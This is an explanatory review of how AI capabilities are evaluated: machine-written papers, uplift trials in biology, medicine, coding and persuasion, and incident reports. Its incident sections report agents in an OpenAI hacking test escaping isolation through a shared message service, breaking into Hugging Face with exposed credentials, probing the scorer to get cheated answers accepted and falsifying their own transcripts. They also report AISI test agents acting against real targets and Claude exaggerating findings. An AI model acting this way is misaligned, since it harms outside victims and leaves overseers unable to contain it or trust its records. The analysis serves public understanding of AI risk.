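Some developers have instead submitted machine-written papers to conferences, where the referees do not know who or what wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues give two examples. In 2025, Sakana submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. ACL 2025, a major conference on language processing, accepted a paper by a system called Zochi, although humans helped prepare the manuscript and answer the referees.

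Blind review avoids prejudice against machines, but acceptance depends partly on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Referees often lack expertise in the exact topic and have only a few hours to review each paper.

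The larger problem is that failures can go unreported. A developer can easily generate many papers and announce only the acceptances. If a weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 would give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Sakana disclosed that it had submitted three papers, so readers can interpret its one acceptance. In a shadow evaluation, the researchers choose the questions before they see the results and publish the reviews even if they are bad.

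Having AI models review the papers is cheaper still. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports on five papers whose questions an agent chose. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rated all five good enough for a workshop and gave them an average of 5.4 out of 10, while Muse Wonder gave them an average of 4.1. Both rated the papers high on correctness and low on novelty. But the models were given only the finished papers, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) warns that a paper can seem sound even when its authors never ran the experiments as described. It also points out that when an agent chooses its own question, a weak paper may be due to a poor idea, poor execution or both. Shadow evaluations largely remove this ambiguity because a researcher supplies the question.

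*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives a more favourable account of machine-written research. The researchers who ran the agents found the drafts they checked "not obviously worse than an average paper in the same fields". This does not necessarily contradict the two rejections, because a top conference would also reject an average paper. The researchers were also judging their own system's output and could not keep up with it, estimating that weeks of production created months of reviewing. Even so, they report that agents found and corrected every error the researchers know of before any human looked at the work, which is much better than the self-correction in the shadow evaluations.

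### How much two rejections can show

Two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%, by the convention used earlier for runs of failures. The result is somewhat more informative than this suggests, because both papers fell well short of acceptance and for similar reasons. But two questions cannot represent AI research as a whole, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that agents might do better on incremental projects that need less creativity. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call the findings tentative, although their title, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, doesn't include that qualification.

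The study also has no human comparison. The original authors worked for much longer and used far more processor time than the agents, so it is unclear whether a good researcher with six days and the same budget would have written an acceptable paper. The researchers reply that the agents left much of their budget unused, that they had to answer only one question from each paper, and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. These are good reasons to doubt that more time alone would have helped, but they do not establish what a person could have done in six days.

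The reviewers knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. One noted in an aside that the agent's paper missed the point of the original, a comparison that a blind referee could not have made. Africa and Nguyen are also co-authors of the evaluation, and Stephan Rabanser belongs both to its core team and to the group behind the paper on table models. The researchers respond that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they invite other experts to judge the published material. The AI reviews lend this verdict some support, since they raised many of the same criticisms. However, they might have rejected a good paper too, and this can't be checked with only two papers, both of them bad. A better check would be to mix the agents' papers with human attempts at the same questions and hide which was which.

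Some members of the core team are known for the view that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves into a runaway superintelligence any time soon. This could influence which questions they choose, how they set up the agents and what they notice in the logs, as they disclose. Before the runs, they asked twelve collaborators for predictions, and the median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve, which turned out to be too pessimistic. The collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or could not let go of an early conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan would like future core teams to include "adversarial collaborators", who would have a reason to look for explanations the others might miss.

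Another objection, from a reader who commented on their essay, is that keeping track of goals, budgets and time may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. The OpenClaw bug provides some evidence for this. It forced the software to reset 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time, which could have contributed to forgotten instructions. The researchers doubt that the resets mattered much, because the two papers were similarly poor. But this comparison is weak because the agents were working on different questions.

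A rerun with another model and scaffold is better evidence. The researchers gave the question about table models to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and made no novel contribution, although this time it found and used a real dataset. The published author reviews cover only the two OpenClaw papers, so the verdict on the Codex paper comes from the evaluators.

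The rerun clearly reproduced the poor research, but it is less clear that it reproduced all five failures. The OpenClaw agents left most of their money unspent, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly a hundred hours left. Kirgis and colleagues count both as poor resource management, but they are opposite mistakes, and a scaffold that paced the agent's spending might prevent either. After their pilot runs, the researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw set-up, with limited success. They could not use Fable 5 to do the research itself because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to test more papers and newer models, including Opus 5.

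Results will be difficult to compare over time. The paper on personality traits is now public, so a new agent with web access could find it. An unpublished paper would avoid that problem, but the new question may be easier or harder. Tasks on live websites have a similar weakness. Apple can change its forms or review process, and each published run gives later agents more information to look up. If an agent published an app without help next year, part of the improvement might come from guides written in the meantime.

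### Reading logs at scale

Kapoor and colleagues released the complete logs of the app study. In the shadow evaluations, the original paper for one question was not yet public in August 2026, so the agent's paper and detailed logs for that question were still unavailable. A drawback of using unpublished work is that outsiders have to wait to check the evaluation.

*Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, a newer paper by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues from the same Princeton group, reports that evaluators are struggling with the volume of logs. Many now use agents to search the logs, but those agents can miss things and need evaluation themselves. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) goes further and uses agents' records to measure how well they conduct research. Automatic scoring would let evaluators compare many more runs, but they would again have to decide in advance what to look for.

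## Trials and field studies with human users

Evaluators who give an agent one long task try to minimise human help, so their results show what the agent can do largely by itself. But most people use models as assistants and may not benefit from everything a model can do. They may leave out an important fact, fail to recognise the right answer, or be able to do the job just as well without help. An uplift trial measures what changes when people have access to a model.

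Researchers assign volunteers at random to work with or without the model. The two groups then differ only by chance in skill, motivation and other traits, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. If a share p₁ of people succeed with the model and p₀ without it, the uplift is the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁ / p₀. The comparison group usually keeps the tools people would otherwise use, such as a search engine, so that the trial measures what the model adds to them.

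Researchers should also name the main outcome before they see the results. If a model has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that models could help untrained people do dangerous biological work. Leading models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, took part in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus.

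All 153 participants could use the internet. The researchers gave 77 of them the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and blocked language models for the other 76. All participants had four hours of training in using models before the random assignment. The staff who assessed their work did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

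The lack of a significant difference does not rule out an effect, because too few people completed the tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial's statistical power, or chance of detecting an effect of a given size, was about 36% for a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Raising the power to 80% would take roughly 400 people in each group, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

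Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The most notable difference, 68.8% compared with 55.3%, fell just short of statistical significance. This difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but that comparison is less reliable because access to a model could have affected who kept attending. More people in the group with models also completed each of the intermediate steps the researchers tracked, except for one of the 22.

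After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis. They estimate that access to models makes success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions of the analysis are right, there is an 85.5% probability that access improves the chance of success, but a fivefold benefit is very unlikely for these models and users. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than a clear result on the main outcome would have been.

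The small benefit contrasts with the models' strong benchmark scores. Experts write the questions in many biology benchmarks and use technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. In one task, the models often gave incorrect recommendations. About 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because some practical skills are easier to learn by watching someone else. The benchmarks therefore poorly predicted what novices would achieve, although trained scientists might have benefited much more from the same models.

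The result also provides little evidence about newer models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the month the paper appeared, and METR's time horizon on software tasks is about six times as long for that model as for OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial. Progress in software does not translate directly into progress in biology, but the trial can't put an upper limit on how much later models help. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

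### Members of the public seeking medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having these problems at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

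The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, and collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models in conversation with users | 66% to 73%, depending on the model | Not reported |
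| Users after the conversation | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without an assigned model had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people with one. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. The models could answer most of the scenarios correctly, but access to them did not help people and may have made people worse at identifying the condition.

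Transcripts show how information was lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were relevant. Users' own lists were not much better, with 38.7% of the conditions relevant. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

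Tests without human users did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored over 80% on examination questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the trial. When the researchers replaced the human participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than real people and identified relevant conditions in different scenarios.

The trial used invented cases, so it cannot show how people would act when they were frightened or in pain. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and the models were old by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. A newer model might ask better questions, but its users might still ignore its best suggestions. Payments to the 1,298 participants, at £2.25 each, came to about £2,900, far less than it would cost to repeat the laboratory trial, so cost is not the main obstacle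 to testing a newer model.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each of 246 tasks, instead of each programmer, to allow or forbid AI, so they could compare the same programmers' work with and without it (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

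Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%. This gap is a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, whatever the effect of today's tools.

An earlier trial found the opposite. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster on one complex task, although the confidence interval was wide. Both results could be right, because the METR developers were working on mature projects they already knew well, which may have left less for AI to add.

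In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had left some tasks out of the study for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

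Random assignment cannot correct for tasks that never enter a trial. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time. But if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, even a perfectly run trial will show no saving. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, which can bias the comparison even among the tasks they submitted.

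METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but describes its data as very weak evidence of the speed-up's size. In its February progress report, METR still takes the data to suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". That conclusion depends heavily on METR's interviews and its judgement about the direction of the bias, since both confidence intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR is now considering shorter experiments with higher pay, because finding people who will work without a tool gets harder as the tool becomes more useful.

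### Coding output in the field

Field studies avoid this problem by observing people's ordinary work, but researchers do not control who uses AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests accepted into its code.

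The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if adopters' output rises by 50% while their colleagues' rises by 20%, the estimated effect is a 25% gain (1.5 / 1.2).

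The main estimate is that AI multiplied developers' output by 1.46 at the level of use they had reached by April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when they first adopted AI. The rest of the gain grew with accumulated use, but productive developers also accumulate use faster, so some of the causation may run the other way. Two other methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. There is good evidence that output increased, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

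The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The company did not undo a larger share of changes, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss code that is hard to maintain or has faults nobody has noticed yet.

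He and colleagues tried to measure how much each new model had contributed. When they added an invented model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. They therefore could not separate the effect of better models from that of the company's rapidly growing use of AI. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer projects but only 12% in older ones, where the gain was not significant. This fits METR's earlier finding of a slowdown on mature projects.

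A large increase in code may lead to only a small increase in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. Developers who adopted all three kinds of tool (autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents) made 180% more commits (recorded sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases.

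Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code. In a simplified version of their model, with a single stage of production, output Y depends on the amount of code X and human effort H:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponents follow from their estimate that the elasticity of substitution is 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. The equal weights are only for illustration. If X and H both start at 1, tripling the code raises output by 24%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. However, they estimated the elasticity from the same pattern the model is meant to explain, so the model is not independent evidence that human work is the bottleneck. Some of the extra commits may also have little value.

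The study also examined four application marketplaces. The number of new applications has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The new applications may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them. The study does not cover software that companies build for internal use, where the benefits could be larger.

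### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion, which models can use on people directly, whereas people in the medical trial had to ask for information and then act on the answer. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated a UK policy position on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

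| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, had been paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

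The AI systems wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the systems to human speed and length, they did no better than the coached debaters. Their advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information they can provide. A test that compared single arguments of equal length would probably have missed this. Across the groups, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, so part of the advantage may not depend on accuracy.

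In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The trials ended in May 2026 and the first version of the paper appeared in June, so these results were much more current than those of the medical trial.

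When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants were paid volunteers whose political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas a campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot for that long.

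## Incident reports from systems in use

Investigators write an incident report after something has gone wrong, such as a break-in, and try to work out what the AI system did and why, whereas researchers running a trial or field study decide beforehand what to measure.

An incident report can establish that a behaviour occurred with real targets and that nobody staged it to impress. It usually can't show how often the system had the same opportunity and did nothing harmful, so readers can't calculate a rate. Nobody held the conditions constant either, so it is hard to tell which ones affected the behaviour. The organisation whose system caused the incident is often the only one with complete logs.

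### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole operation to "an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

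OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, the benchmark of known software flaws described earlier, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The agents found they could leave one another messages in a shared internal service, and exploited flaws in that service to get online. They then found login credentials that other people had exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

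Two organisations had separate evidence of this, so there is little doubt that it happened. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days at OpenAI's offices. The reviewers received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They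 could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

OpenAI chose the period the reviewers could study, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report. It also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The reviewers say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They disclose that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their main claims.

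The reviewers originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. By the end of their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. To check how complete this set was, they tried to trace a random sample of messages to the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

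OpenAI then invited the reviewers back and provided a much larger set, covering agents that had used the message board. The reviewers matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set (95% Wilson interval: about 95% to 99.8%). They learned only on this third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, so their report would have missed this if the investigation had ended as planned.

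### How many agents took part

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents but withheld the exact number. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined.

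The low figure includes agents that never found the board, while the high one describes agents already surrounded by others planning an attack. Both figures may not hold for other tasks. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when their tasks were harder and when they were allowed more reasoning.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The share that can't be solved with the assigned flaw may be higher, because OpenAI's version also gave credit for using a different flaw.

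### Where the two accounts differ

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the benchmark in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI gives much the same explanation in its technical report, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the required answer for any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. In fact, OpenAI had not included such a check.

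The reviewers looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 of these agents expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records, so most had both motives. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The two accounts therefore differ mainly in emphasis. The reviewers have better evidence for theirs, but they used a language model to classify the agents and did not have time to check the results carefully. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the companies later edited their public accounts, and that one edit toned down a statement about answer keys.

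The accounts are harder to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The reviewers found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent had made the record show a false result. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the ones it gave the reviewers. Neither report settles this, and the reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs.

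The reviewers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the logs, although it was one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have caught any.

The reviewers do not know why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its claims that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make such attacks over a hundred times less likely, and that its new monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover both and could take weeks or months.

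### Ability, inclination and containment

The attack is strong evidence that a large group of these agents, with generous budgets, can break into a real company's systems, but it doesn't show that a single agent could. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent could not have managed alone. For example, some agents sacrificed their own chance of success to run experiments for the others. The incident is also better evidence about the research model than about GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents. One Sol agent did run code on a Hugging Face server, but it was repeating another agent's method.

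The agents were also willing to attack. Many wrote that what they were doing was outside their task, but few stopped for that reason. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. The reviewers' search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. However, OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and had switched off safeguards that are present in the models its customers use. The same model might behave very differently if it were given solvable tasks and clear instructions about what is off limits.

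Working containment would have stopped the agents despite their ability and inclination. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. In early July, the agents took down the shared service by overloading it. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before agents got online again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

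Better isolation could have prevented the incident without reducing the models' capabilities or their tendency to attack. A company with no incidents may therefore have harmless models or dangerous models that are well contained.

### A spying campaign that outsiders could not check

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic said that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few important decisions. The attackers pretended to be doing legitimate security testing and split the operation into tasks that looked harmless. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

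Security researchers objected that they could verify very little of this. Anthropic did not name the victims or explain how it had measured the share of work that Claude did. It also left out the technical traces, such as network addresses, that defenders usually share to help others look for the same attacker. Anthropic soon corrected one figure, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The public had to rely on Anthropic's word for nearly everything, though companies can have good reasons to protect victims. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the victim published first and outsiders read the agents' transcripts.

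If Anthropic's account is accurate, Claude could carry out many steps of a real attack under human direction. The incident does not show that Claude could have run the campaign alone, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It is also weak evidence about Claude's own inclinations, since the attackers had lied about what they were doing. The safeguards against customer misuse failed, but no agent escaped from a test environment. Estimating how often those safeguards fail would also require data on the attempts they blocked.

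### Turning an incident into a rate

Investigators can calculate a rate if they know how many times the system ran. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of hacking ability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that, in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, the attempts were unsuccessful and, as far as AISI knows, did no harm.

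Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 4.5% to 14%. The 19 actions can't be treated as independent cases because they came from only ten runs. Readers also can't use the split between the models to compare their rates without knowing how many runs each model had and in how many of them it overstepped.

The 8% figure applies to the conditions of this test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. A customer's agent might overstep much less often with its safeguards on and a clear list of prohibited actions, or more often if its task were longer or more frustrating.

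The published rate also depends on which runs were counted. The 122 runs covered two challenges, and AISI investigated them because something had gone wrong. If AISI had also done 1,098 similar runs that month, none with an unsanctioned action, the rate across all 1,220 would be 0.8%, a tenth of the published figure. To estimate how often this happens in its hacking tests generally, AISI would have to apply the same search to tests in which it had noticed no problem.

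The case is better evidence of the agents' inclinations than of their abilities. They tried to act against real targets but failed. AISI had given them internet access, so the incident does not show whether they could have escaped from a closed environment, though it does show that AISI's containment was too weak for what they did. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not anticipated such severe behaviour and saw signs of possible deception.

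### Late and missing reports

The time between an incident and the first report of it varied from days to months.

| Incident | When it happened or came to light | First report to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign using Claude | Anthropic detected it in September 2025 | November 2025, by Anthropic |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
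| AISI's hacking test | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 4 August, by AISI |
| OpenAI agent on an Australian government health portal | June 2026 | September 2026, to the Australian government |

Some delay is reasonable because companies need time to contain an attack, warn the people affected and avoid publishing mistakes. The reviewers of the Hugging Face incident changed their account substantially as they received more data, so an immediate report would have been less accurate. But a company can tell an affected organisation that something has happened long before it can publish a full explanation.

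In the Australian case, about three months passed before the government received a report. Anyone who used the public record in July or August to judge the safety of OpenAI's agents would have missed this incident. Evidence can also disappear before a report arrives. An organisation that deletes its server logs after 90 days, for example, may no longer be able to check what the agent did. The developer's logs would then be the only detailed record.

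Other incidents may never become public. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but a smaller organisation might not have. Failed attempts are even easier to overlook, and AISI found the ones in its test because of an alert on its own systems. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this was unrelated to the July attack. It described the May episode in the August report, after the larger incident led it to search its past training and test runs.

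Counts of published incidents are a poor measure of whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous, because they also depend on how thoroughly developers look for incidents and how many they disclose. If developers disclosed one incident in five last year and three in five this year, the published total would triple even if the true number stayed the same. A company that searches its logs thoroughly and reports what it finds can also look worse than one that does neither.

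## How the choice of method changes what the public is told

In 2026, news readers could learn that Claude makes training code 52 times as fast, that it leads a quarter of the research at Anthropic, that OpenAI has an automated research intern, and that experts had rejected papers written by AI agents. All four are about whether AI can do AI research. The stakes are high because a system that could do all of that research might build its own successor. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and many forecasts of explosive progress assume it will happen.

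### Four answers to one question

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes a test the company runs on every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

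According to a footnote, the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative. That seems right, since the test stayed the same while the result rose seventeenfold. The human figure is less useful because it doesn't show how far a person would get in a week.

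In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic reviewed internal records, including Slack messages, and put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

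The percentage of work that Claude leads depends on whether work is counted in jobs or hours. If Claude led 26 half-hour jobs and people led 74 eight-hour jobs, Claude would lead 26% of the jobs but only about 2% of the working time.

OpenAI announced in September that "according to our measurements" it now had an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a claim about what the system can do, not how reliably it does it. In the six months before the announcement, over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The company's later update, described earlier, estimated that agents succeeded at 35% of such tasks in October.

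OpenAI also calculated that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An eight-hour run adds the same amount to the total whether the agent succeeds or fails.

The fourth result comes from the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues. Agents tried to answer the same questions as two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers rejected the attempts.

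| Result | Who measured it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up rose from about 3x to about 52x | Anthropic, on its own test | In a year, Claude became far better at speeding up a given piece of training code |
| Claude "leads" 26% of research work | Anthropic, from its own records | By Anthropic's classification, Claude can do most of the task, under supervision, in about a quarter of the work |
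| Automated research intern | OpenAI, by its own definition | OpenAI's agents can complete some well-defined tasks of a few days, with human direction |
| Both papers rejected | Outside researchers and the original authors | Given six days and a research question, two agents did not produce a publishable paper |

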